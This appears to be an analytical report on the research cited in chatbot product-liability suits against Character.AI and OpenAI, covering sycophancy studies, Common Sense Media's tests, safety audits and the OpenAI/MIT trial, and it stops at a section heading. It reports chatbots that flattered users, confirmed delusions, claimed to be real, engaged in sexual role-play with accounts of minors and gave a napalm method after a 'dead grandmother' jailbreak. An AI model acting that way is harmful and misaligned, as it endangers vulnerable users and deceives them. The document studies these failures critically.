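# Research on companion chatbots and youth mental health cited in Social Media Victims Law Center suits

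## The lawsuits and what they use research for

Companion chatbots are programs that people use mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Two of the best known are Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with fictional characters. Many people also look for company in general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2024, families and users in the United States have sued the makers of both kinds of product, alleging that long use led to suicide, self-harm or delusions. Several cases concern children.

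The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), a Seattle firm that became known for suing social media companies, has brought many of these suits, often with Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organization formerly called the Tech Justice Law Project. Its lawyers rely on product liability, treating a chatbot as a manufactured product and arguing that its design was defective and that its maker failed to warn people about it. They use research because a plaintiff in a product liability case has to connect the design with the injury.

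### The suits and where they stand

Megan Garcia filed the first suit in October 2024, against Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida, over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A second suit, *A.F.*, followed in Texas that December, and SMVLC filed three more against Character.AI in Colorado and New York in September 2025.

The court dismissed Garcia's case in January 2026 after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. The number and the states match *A.F.* and the three September suits. The terms were not public at the time. About a week later, Character.AI and SMVLC issued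 a joint statement promising to keep working together on youth safety. Because Garcia's case never went to trial, no jury weighed the science, and the settlement left no finding about whether the chatbot caused any harm.

The OpenAI suits are ongoing. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law Project filed seven of them in California state courts on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager (Fortune, 2025). The teenager, Amaurie Lacey, died at 17. The claims include wrongful death, assisted suicide, involuntary manslaughter and negligence, along with product-liability and consumer-protection claims (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). Some plaintiffs are bereaved families. Others survived delusions that, according to Tech Justice Law Project, led to involuntary commitment, debt or damage to their professional reputations. All seven suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT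 in May 2024.

A California judge coordinated the OpenAI cases on February 3, 2026, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). The order covered twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and they are now together in San Francisco. In August, in an early organizational step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No judge in the Character.AI or OpenAI cases appears to have ruled on expert evidence, which means deciding whether a scientist's opinion is well enough supported to go before a jury.

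In October 2026 SMVLC and Tech Justice Law (2026) sued OpenAI over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family's lawyers allege that he had no history of mental illness and came to believe, through months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT, that life was only suffering. They expect the case to join the San Francisco proceeding. Tech Justice Law also announced two other suits, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, which it brought with a different firm.

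Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, and their suits are easy to confuse with SMVLC's. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They point to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, as a sign that the company was building dependency. But a deception claim depends largely on what OpenAI said and knew, and much less on why a particular person became ill.

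### What a study can prove in court

Lawyers in a case like Garcia's or Lacey's have to address two separate questions about cause. General causation is whether a product can cause a given kind of harm at all. In drug litigation, for example, the plaintiff needs evidence that a pill can cause strokes before anyone asks whether it caused this patient's stroke. Published research helps most with general causation. Specific causation is whether the product caused this person's harm. Studies of other people help only indirectly with that, so lawyers rely on medical records, the person's chat logs and an expert who can address other possible causes.

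Research can also bear on what the company knew. According to the lawyers in one of the November suits, California requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers that were known or knowable, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when it made and distributed the product. A study's date therefore matters as much as its method. A careful experiment published after the injury may help establish that a danger is real, but it is poor evidence that the company should have warned about it beforehand. A much weaker study published early enough might have given the company a reason to investigate.

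The studies in this debate differ in what they can establish. In a product test, researchers pose as users and record the chatbot's replies. This can show what a chatbot is capable of producing, but not how often ordinary users get such replies or what happens to those users afterwards. In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question people once, which can show that heavy use and distress go together, but not which came first. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so they can attribute later differences to the conditions, at least for the outcomes they measured and the kind of people they recruited.

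No ethics board would approve an experiment designed to make people delusional or suicidal, so researchers measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness or willingness to apologize. Linking those outcomes to a death or a breakdown requires further argument.

### The research in the Brooks complaint

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur from Ontario, is one of the seven plaintiffs of November 2025. His case is not about young people, but his lawyers' filing, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), contains a long passage on the scientific literature. They allege that he asked ChatGPT a simple question about pi in May 2025 and, over the following weeks, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption that protects payments. He spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and each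 time its answer confirmed the discovery. He wrote to the National Security Agency and the Canadian police. The episode ended after he described his findings to Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance of their being true was near zero.

To explain how this could happen, the lawyers quote a finding about sycophancy. Its wording comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The lawyers footnote fourteen academic works, five on chatbots and mental health and nine on psychosis. They also use OpenAI's published figures on users in distress and an analysis by Steven Adler, who ran Brooks's chats through OpenAI's safety software.

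Brooks's lawyers do not mention the research that people most often bring up in public debate. They leave out the risk assessment of Character.AI by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The assessment is a safety rating based on research and on testers' conversations with the product. Megan Garcia cited it in testimony to the US Senate, and Kentucky cited it in the state's own suit, but neither of those is an SMVLC complaint. Brooks's lawyers also leave out Common Sense Media's survey, the source of the much-repeated figure that 72% of teenagers have tried AI companions, and the 2025 studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT.

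| Research | Place in the Brooks complaint |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy | Paragraph 84, credited to OpenAI |
| Adler's analysis of Brooks's chats | Paragraph 56 |
| OpenAI's figures on users in distress | Paragraph 97 |
| Five works on chatbots and mental health, 2023–2025 | Footnotes 3 to 7 |
| Nine works on psychosis, 2012–2025 | Footnotes 8 to 14 |
| Common Sense Media's Character.AI assessment | None; it figures in Garcia's Senate testimony and Kentucky's suit |
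| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies | None; public debate |
| Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers | None; public debate |

The table covers only Brooks's case. *Garcia* and *A.F.* were filed in 2024, so neither original complaint can have cited research from 2025. The other six OpenAI complaints of November 2025 may share some of Brooks's references. The closing pages of his complaint call him "Allan Madden" and mention the loss of "her job and apartment," apparently text left over from the Madden suit filed the same day. This suggests a common template, though the scientific passages may still differ.

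### "OpenAI's own research"

In paragraph 84 the lawyers write that "OpenAI's own research" found that talking with sycophantic models made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. The sentence matches the abstract of the sycophancy paper almost word for word, but OpenAI did not write that paper. Its six authors give addresses at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and none lists an affiliation with OpenAI. The company's models were among those they tested.

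The misattribution matters because if OpenAI had run the experiments, the results would be evidence of what the company knew. But they are outside work from October 2025, five months after Brooks's crisis, so they provide very little evidence about what OpenAI should have told him in May. The paper can support general causation, for which it is serious but narrow evidence.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how readily eleven models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault, all of them posts whose readers had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. In an experiment, 800 adults then each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. Half were randomly assigned a version instructed to treat the participant's conduct as justified, and half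 a version instructed to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted that version more and were more likely to want to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

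*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science* in March 2026, added another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the new experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery changed their judgment about as much either way. If that holds generally, a label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would not protect them from this effect.

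Brooks's lawyers allege that constant agreement distorted his judgment. The experiments are good evidence that agreement can do that, even in a single conversation and in people with no special vulnerability, but they leave much of his case unsupported. The participants were American adults with a mean age of 38. The researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to spare them distress, and did not measure delusions, depression or self-harm. They also compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the effect of disapproval. The experiments did not test prolonged flattery, such as ten hours a day for three weeks.

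### The footnotes

Brooks's lawyers write in paragraph 98 that recent literature links several risks and mechanisms to psychosis-like experiences in chatbot users. The footnote cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which Zhong, Luo and Zhang pooled randomized trials of chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety. They found modest improvements in both conditions over short courses of treatment, but these had faded by the three-month follow-up. The meta-analysis doesn't support the claim that chatbots bring on psychosis. The next footnote, attached to a passage about the danger of human-like mannerisms, cites a small 2025 pilot study in which Hasei and colleagues also looked for a benefit, testing generative chatbots as a way to ease the psychological burden on children and young adults with cancer.

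A more charitable reading of these two citations is that if chatbots can improve mood, they may also be able to harm the mind. That argument is reasonable, but the lawyers do not make it, and a defense expert would point out that the therapeutic programs in such trials are different products from GPT-4o.

The other chatbot references are more relevant to the claims. The lawyers cite Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), whose title begins "Your robot therapist is not your therapist," for the risk that users over-rely on a chatbot and mistake its role. They cite De Freitas and colleagues (2023), on the safety of generative AI in mental health, for the charge that ChatGPT mirrors distorted beliefs instead of challenging them. All of these papers, though, came out before Brooks's crisis, and the three from 2023 came out before OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The early dates help a failure-to-warn claim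 because they show that the concern was already in print.

Most of the remaining references concern "aberrant salience," a term from the study of psychosis for attaching great significance to things that do not deserve it, such as a number or a stranger's glance. According to one influential account, delusions are a person's attempt to make sense of this feeling of significance. The lawyers suggest that a chatbot that calls every idea revolutionary can trigger or worsen the process, and the account resembles what they say happened to Brooks.

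The nine works, however, offer little evidence about chatbots. Their titles concern psychosis, schizophrenia and people at risk of them, and none mentions chatbots. In paragraph 107 the lawyers write that the dopamine disturbance behind aberrant salience "is believed to occur with certain AI chatbot and social media usage," and cite a 2012 study by Roiser and colleagues of people at risk of psychosis, published ten years before ChatGPT was released. In paragraph 113 they cite a 2021 review of brain-imaging studies in schizophrenia for a sentence about chatbots' lack of empathy and failure to recognize a crisis. These works may support a theory of how delusions form, but the lawyers added the claim that ChatGPT triggers the mechanism, and an expert would have to establish that link at trial.

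Some of the boldest statements have no footnote. The lawyers refer, between paragraphs 74 and 91, to case reports of first episodes in people with no earlier delusions, and to a link between hours of uninterrupted use and risk. Both would matter a great deal to general causation, but nobody can check them without references.

### What the case rests on instead

Brooks's lawyers concede in paragraph 77 that "more research is needed" on how widespread the problem is, and in paragraph 112 they call it "an emerging but under-researched risk." These concessions do little harm at this stage because a complaint does not have to prove the case. A judge generally takes the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Internal company documents, sworn testimony and expert reports come later, and a plaintiff whose complaint cites weak research can still bring a better study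 to trial.

The Brooks complaint rests mainly on dated chat logs of what Brooks typed and what ChatGPT answered. On specific causation, these logs are probably stronger evidence than any paper in the footnotes. When Brooks reported that his brother thought he was manic, ChatGPT told him he was not delusional. When he said he was obsessed from waking to sleeping, it praised the obsession. A contradiction from another chatbot helped end the episode, which fits the allegation that ChatGPT's agreement was keeping it going. Still, the logs cannot show what would have happened to Brooks without ChatGPT. On that point, his lawyers allege that he had no earlier mental illness, which OpenAI can test against his medical records.

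The best evidence of what the company knew also comes from outside the academic literature. The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that an update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic." OpenAI said it withdrew the update. OpenAI made this admission only weeks before Brooks asked about pi, so it supports the claim about the company's knowledge for which paragraph 84 mistakenly relies on work by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The lawyers also cite an August 2025 OpenAI post acknowledging that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Because the post came after Brooks's crisis was over, it is better evidence of the defect than of what OpenAI knew in May.

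## Common Sense Media's tests of companion apps

Common Sense Media (2023) began rating AI products in November 2023. Its researchers pose as teenagers in conversations with a chatbot, then judge the product against eight principles, including keeping children safe, supporting human connection and handling data responsibly. They assign a risk level (minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable) for each principle and another for the product overall.

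According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which describes the method as of 2026, staff estimate how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. They rate any harm in the worst class as an unacceptable risk, even if they expect it to happen infrequently. They often run a prompt several times because a chatbot can answer the same question differently. They describe the overall rating as a judgment by researchers and expert advisers, not an average or the result of any other formula.

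Common Sense Media brought in Stanford medical school's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, which the psychiatrist Nina Vasan founded and directs, for its work on companion chatbots. Vasan and her colleague Darja Djordjevic gave "input and guidance" on the Character.AI assessment. The lab's psychiatrists had a larger role in a later study of general-purpose assistants. They helped run the tests, and the scenarios drew on their experience treating patients.

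### Character.AI, April 2025

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI used test accounts modeled on users of several ages, including 14 and 17. Testers looked for harms from a published list: sexual misconduct and violence, manipulation within the "relationship," misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm. Of the companion platforms they tested, only Character.AI admitted teenagers. By then, it had added protections for teenage accounts in response to the lawsuits.

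Those protections worked some of the time. In text chats, companions refused many sexual prompts from teenage accounts. When a user showed obvious signs of possible self-harm, companions generally offered a suicide hotline or another suitable answer. Most companions appropriately redirected talk of violence, at least at first, and disputed false claims about vaccines.

The clearest gap was in voice mode, where the protections seemed to disappear for some testers. One companion had declined in text to explain how to make napalm but gave the ingredients and method aloud. Others took part in sexual role-play with accounts modeled on a 14-year-old, in one case after the tester had been explicit about age. The app kept a written transcript of these exchanges in the chat window.

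Testers also got bad answers with indirect prompts. When one described hearing voices, not eating and other signs of mania, the companion, which had earlier expressed concern, became enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. When another reported abuse by a father, the companion threatened "extreme measures" against him. Asking for brutal honesty with swearing almost always produced verbal abuse and seemed to loosen other safeguards for a while. On every test account, companions claimed to be real in several exchanges. A notice under each chat stated that they were not, but the testers stopped seeing it.

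Common Sense Media rated Character.AI unacceptable on child safety, effectiveness and human connection, high-risk on four other principles and moderate on one. It granted that companions could encourage creativity, offer a teenager a place to talk or give sensible advice about friendship. But it argued that nobody can count on getting only those benefits, because the same companions will discuss almost any subject a user raises. Teenagers are more impulsive than adults and become attached more easily, and the company relied on users to state their own age. Common Sense Media therefore rated the product "Unacceptable" overall and recommended that nobody under 18 use it.

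Part of the support for that rating came from the lawsuits. The organization listed Sewell Setzer's death and the experiences of the two Texas children in *A.F.* among the known harms. It also stated as fact that a companion had encouraged Setzer to take his life, an allegation no court had tested. A lawyer who cited the assessment as independent support for those cases would therefore be relying partly on the cases' own allegations.

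The organization was also stricter about evidence of benefit than about evidence of harm. It criticized a study in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness, because the study lasted a week and people in the control group followed a similar pattern. Those objections are fair, but its own testers did not follow any real users, so they had even less evidence when they warned of dependence and worsening illness. They acknowledged that research on excessive use was still limited.

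### Other companions and general assistants

Common Sense Media published its assessments of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika on April 30, 2025. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) extended the "Unacceptable" rating to social AI companions as a class. It reported that testers easily got around age limits and drew out sexual exchanges, racial stereotypes and dangerous advice. The testers found that Replika raised the possibility of an intimate relationship almost immediately, even when the user had asked for a friend.

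In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) advised that no one under 18 use Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Its testers reported that the chatbot took part in planning a joint suicide and returned to harmful subjects in later conversations, while refusing some ordinary requests for emotional support. Robbie Torney, who ran the organization's AI programs, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) that only about one in five conversations containing clear self-harm or suicide content led to an appropriate crisis response. He did not give the number of conversations. Torney added that *The Washington Post* had reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results, which makes this the best-checked of the organization's assessments.

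Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on conditions including anxiety, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. The researchers used teenage accounts where the companies offered them, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not. All four chatbots had improved at handling explicit statements about suicide. In single exchanges, they generally responded to such statements as serious and gave a crisis line.

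The chatbots did worse when symptoms emerged gradually. A tester who had already shown signs of psychosis told Gemini about a personal crystal ball that delivered messages nobody else received, and Gemini called the ability remarkable. Meta AI recognized vomiting after meals as a possible sign of an eating disorder, then dropped the subject when the tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was better at connecting scattered symptoms and harder to distract. But safeguards weakened across the products as conversations grew longer, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in its product that August. Common Sense Media rated this use of chatbots "Unacceptable" for teenagers.

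In January 2026 Common Sense Media warned against AI toys and xAI's chatbot Grok. In May it published *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), an assessment of five therapy apps. This time it disclosed the scale of its testing, which covered more than 3,100 exchanges. It rated the popular app Wysa "unacceptable." Two apps for schools did better. When testers simulated a crisis on each, a trained person called the account's guardian within 15 minutes.

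### How often did the chatbots fail?

In its Character.AI assessment, Common Sense Media did not state how many conversations its testers held, how many people did the testing or what share of replies were harmful. It used phrases such as "some of our testers" and "many instances" instead. The missing numbers matter because the rating method requires an estimate of likelihood. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether voice mode failed in two conversations out of three or two out of fifty.

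Repeating the tests would also be difficult. The organization quoted some prompts word for word, but it hid the companions' names so that readers could not find them. Anyone checking a result would have to use a different character and probably a later version of the underlying model.

The testers also looked for failures, as safety testers should, and wrote some prompts to get past a filter. In one, they asked a companion to play a dead grandmother who used to recite a napalm recipe. Teenagers try such things too, though a product test cannot show how often. In the November 2025 study, Common Sense Media stated that it had not evaluated long-term outcomes or real-world effects on teenagers' mental health.

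### Tests that give counts

ParentsTogether Action (2025), a parents' advocacy group, and Heat Initiative, another campaign group, published a count of harmful interactions on Character.AI. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children, aged 13 to 17 according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*. In 50 hours of conversation with 50 chatbots, they logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. This is good evidence that the harmful replies were not isolated accidents, but the rate comes from adults investigating harm, and a count per hour doesn't show what share of all replies were harmful.

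SMVLC and Tech Justice Law Project had run their own tests for *A.F.* and described them in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024). In August 2024 a tester opened an account as a child who had turned 13 that day, and Character.AI recommended a character called "CEO." The tester typed 80 words, mostly affectionate remarks from a child to a father, and the chatbot generated 4,135 words in a scene that became sexual abuse. In other tests, a "Psychotherapist" character claimed to have practiced for 14 years, and a "Serial Killer" character spent an hour helping a fictional high school student plan a murder.

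The lawyers attached transcripts of several conversations and linked to a screen recording, so outsiders can examine these tests more closely than Common Sense Media's. The word count makes it hard to argue that the user wrote most of the scene. But the plaintiffs' side chose the conversations and gave no failure rate. Answers in their tests also varied from chat to chat. A character they had instructed never to curse listed swear words at once in one chat but hesitated before supplying some in another.

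Peer-reviewed audits are narrower but easier to interpret. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants. One researcher played a teenager in three emergencies, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

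| Pediatricians' rating | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Response fully appropriate | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Recognized the need for further care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |
| Highest rating for empathy | 19 (42%) | 28 (93%) |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the blind rating removes one obvious source of bias. The audit is probably the best evidence here that companion chatbots as a group handle a teenager's crisis worse than general assistants do. It is consistent with the poor marks Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT and its rivals a month later, since many of the failures in that study came from symptoms that built up over a long conversation. But the audit ran only one conversation per emergency with each chatbot, so it can't establish how often any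 single product fails.

Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, ran a test closer to the lawsuits' complaint that chatbots agree too much with users. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to endorse six bad ideas. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without talking to any humans. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity," apparently without detecting the euphemism for suicide. None approved of trying cocaine. Nomi endorsed five of the six ideas, Replika endorsed three, and ChatGPT and Gemini endorsed one each. Of two therapist characters on Character.AI, one endorsed one idea and the other endorsed three.

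Clark reported 19 endorsements out of a possible 60, or 32%. The figures in each of the paper's two results tables add up to 20, but the difference hardly changes the result. A more serious limitation is that one person chose the chatbots, praised them for being supportive and pressed them to take a side. The 32% therefore describes how chatbots behave under pressure rather than in everyday use, although teenagers do press chatbots too.

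The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a higher rate in a test using a fictional 13-year-old who was struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, according to the clinical review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. Averaging these percentages or comparing them closely would be misleading, because each depends on what the testers asked and what they counted as harm.

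### Common Sense Media's interests and the companies' replies

Common Sense Media campaigns for the restrictions that its ratings support. When it released the companion assessments, it also announced that it backed bills in California and New York to protect minors from companion chatbots. According to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots*, opponents of one California bill included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, on free-speech grounds, and business groups that wanted a clearer definition of a companion chatbot and no private right to sue. Common Sense Media launched a petition against Meta's companions alongside its Meta AI findings.

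Common Sense Media's advocacy sometimes goes further than its tests. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026) write in the organization's policy report, *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, that chatbots "have played a key role in tragic outcomes," and name Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Amaurie Lacey, but the product tests could not establish this.

Common Sense Media also has ties to companies whose products it rates. In January 2024, it partnered with OpenAI on AI guidelines and education (THE Journal, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*, 2024). Two years later, the two organizations merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety (Common Sense Media, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, which now runs the assessments on a $20 million annual budget. Common Sense Media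 says funders have no say in the institute's research, KRDO reported.

The campaigning gives the organization a reason to find danger, and the funding gives it a reason to rate ChatGPT and Claude leniently. The results show no clear sign of favoritism. Common Sense Media rated both products "Unacceptable" for mental health support before the institute existed. Its ratings of the products as a whole are milder, with ChatGPT-5 at "high risk" and Claude at "moderate risk," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. If the organization published failure counts, outsiders could check whether such differences are deserved.

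The companies have mostly answered in general terms. A Character.AI spokeswoman told The Markup that the company took safety seriously and had added a system to detect conversations about self-harm, which sometimes directed users to a crisis line. The founder of Nomi's parent company said the app was not for anyone under 18 and that his company kept strengthening its defenses against misuse. Neither addressed the findings. Meta repeatedly said it had fixed the problems, but Torney testified that testers were still getting harmful replies on September 12, 2025. Common Sense Media had given Meta two business days' notice before publishing, which left little time to check the findings.

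### Why the dates matter

Juliana Peralta, whose family brought one of the September 2025 suits against Character.AI, died in November 2023, the month Common Sense Media launched its AI ratings. Setzer died in February 2024. All the tests described here took place after both deaths, so they could not have given the company prior warning, and none covered the version of the product that either child used.

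The tests closest in time to Setzer's death are the plaintiffs' own, described in the *A.F.* complaint. They began in June 2024, four months after he died, and used characters that a tester had created. The earliest dated test on an account registered to a child took place in August, before the first lawsuit but after Character.AI had changed its settings in July, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Common Sense Media tested a version with even more protection for teenagers. If harmful replies got through in April 2025, the earlier product was probably no safer, but this is an inference, because nobody tested that product at the time. The assessment is more useful in a case about an injury after April 2025, because Character.AI could hardly claim by then that nobody had pointed out the problem.

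Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, so researchers can no longer repeat Common Sense Media's tests on teenage accounts as they were in April 2025. ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* links the decision to a year of pressure from parents, lawsuits and research, including studies by ParentsTogether and Common Sense Media.

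## The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies of emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025. Brooks's lawyers do not cite them, but software from that project probably produced some of the most striking numbers in his complaint. One study is a randomized controlled trial in adults. For the other, OpenAI analyzed real ChatGPT conversations and surveyed users. Researchers from both organizations co-wrote both papers, so the lawyers could accurately have called them "OpenAI's own research," a phrase they mistakenly applied to the sycophancy paper.

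### The trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 American adults talked with GPT-4o for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to use it for at least five minutes a day and paid them $100 for finishing. The participants' mean age was 39.9. Only 93 were between 18 and 25, and the trial did not admit minors.

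The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three modes with three kinds of conversation. One mode was text, and the other two used ChatGPT's spoken mode with different instructions. The "engaging" voice had to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and reflect the user's emotions, while the "neutral" voice had to stay formal and distant. People in the open-ended group could discuss anything. The personal group received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they were most grateful for, and the non-personal group received prompts on subjects such as budgeting or the history of technology.

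Fang and colleagues tracked four outcomes by questionnaire, averaging the answers to get each score:

- Loneliness, from 1 to 4, covers feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship.
- Socialization, from 0 to 5, reflects how many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in or could ask for help.
- Emotional dependence, from 1 to 5, measures distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it.
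- Problematic use, from 1 to 5, measures excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences, such as lost sleep or neglected tasks.

None of these measures delusions, depression or suicidal thinking.

### The randomized comparisons

With daily use held equal, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence than people using text. Those assigned personal conversations ended slightly lonelier (by 0.03) but less dependent (by 0.06) than those assigned open-ended ones. These randomized comparisons, which look like the trial's best evidence of cause and effect, are weaker than they seem for several reasons.

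Comparing dependence "at equal daily time" removes part of the engaging voice's effect, because the voice was part of the reason people talked longer. People with that voice chose to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. Without the adjustment, the published figures imply a difference in dependence of only about 0.04. The time estimates are also rough, because the researchers inferred time from the gaps between messages, which probably undercounts the minutes people spend typing long questions.

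The degrees of freedom printed with the main results suggest that the analysis counted each of the 981 people five times, which would make small differences look more certain than they are. In a separate analysis of the weekly questionnaires that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, Fang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between modes or topics. In a third analysis, which accounted for many personal traits, the result on engaging voice and dependence held up, but the results on personal conversation, loneliness and dependence did not.

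About 60% of the 2,539 enrolled participants either quit or failed to meet the rules for completion. If people left the text and voice groups for different reasons, the participants remaining in each group would no longer be comparable.

### What ten more minutes a day would mean

The most often repeated results are that participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier (0.03), more dependent (0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04), and that they socialized less (-0.05). However, daily time was not randomized, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum.

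The graphs show daily use in minutes, but Fang and colleagues converted time into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, before calculating the coefficients. The figure of 0.10 is therefore the difference associated with one standard deviation of extra use, not one extra minute. The paper does not give the standard deviation, but its comparisons of usage between groups imply about 2.7 minutes. On that estimate, ten more minutes a day would be associated with the following differences.

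| Outcome | Scale | Average at first measurement | Difference for ten more minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.13 |
| Socialization | 0–5 | 3.23 | -0.20 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.40 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.15 |

A difference of 0.13 in loneliness equals moving one of eight answers up a step, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes." The difference in dependence is larger, about two steps spread over five statements. But ten minutes a day was a lot in this trial, where participants averaged 5.3 minutes and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Extending the trial's linear trend to the ten hours a day alleged in Brooks's case would predict scores well beyond the end of the scale, so the trend cannot hold that far.

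### Why heavy users might be lonelier anyway

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy use could be a result of loneliness rather than its cause. The trial offers some support for this, since people who started with fewer social contacts tended to use ChatGPT more, but the correlation was weak (-0.09).

Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score to account for existing loneliness, but they could not adjust for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well become lonelier, see fewer friends and spend more time with ChatGPT, even if the chatbot did no harm. For problematic use, part of the link with time spent also arises because the questionnaire includes a question about whether people are spending more and more time on the chatbot.

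The trial also compared only versions of ChatGPT, with no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. OpenAI therefore cannot use the trial to show that ChatGPT relieves loneliness, and plaintiffs cannot use it to show that ChatGPT pulls people away from their friends. Showing general causation requires a comparison between using the product and not using it.

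The trials of therapy chatbots that Brooks's lawyers cite found benefits, but they do not establish how months of unstructured conversation with ChatGPT would affect users. A better test would randomly assign some regular users to cut back or stop, then follow both groups for more than a month.

### Does a more human manner breed dependence?

The lawyers in the Brooks case allege that OpenAI used human-like language and displays of empathy to cultivate emotional dependency. The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial gives this claim little support. People who talked to a chatbot with an expressive voice and instructions to build a deep connection did not become more dependent than people who used text, and they were less dependent when time spent was equal. The formal voice didn't clearly protect people either. Among heavier users, it was associated with less socializing and more problematic use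 than text.

However, software that labeled the chatbot's messages found empathy in 47% of those in text, 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. Comparing the engaging voice with text therefore doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. The two voices make a better comparison because they used the same technology with different personalities. The difference in dependence between them was small.

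If long use causes dependence, the chatbot's design could still contribute to it by encouraging people to talk longer. The engaging voice kept people talking longest, and among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most, the most common condition was engaging voice with no set topic.

The trial also tested a fairly mild form of human-like design. GPT-4o did not play a lover or a fictional character, as chatbots on Character.AI do, and it operated under OpenAI's safety rules. About 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Participants who had used one more often before the trial were more emotionally dependent at the end, but the researchers cannot say whether earlier use made them vulnerable or whether people prone to attachment seek out companion chatbots.

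### Three million conversations

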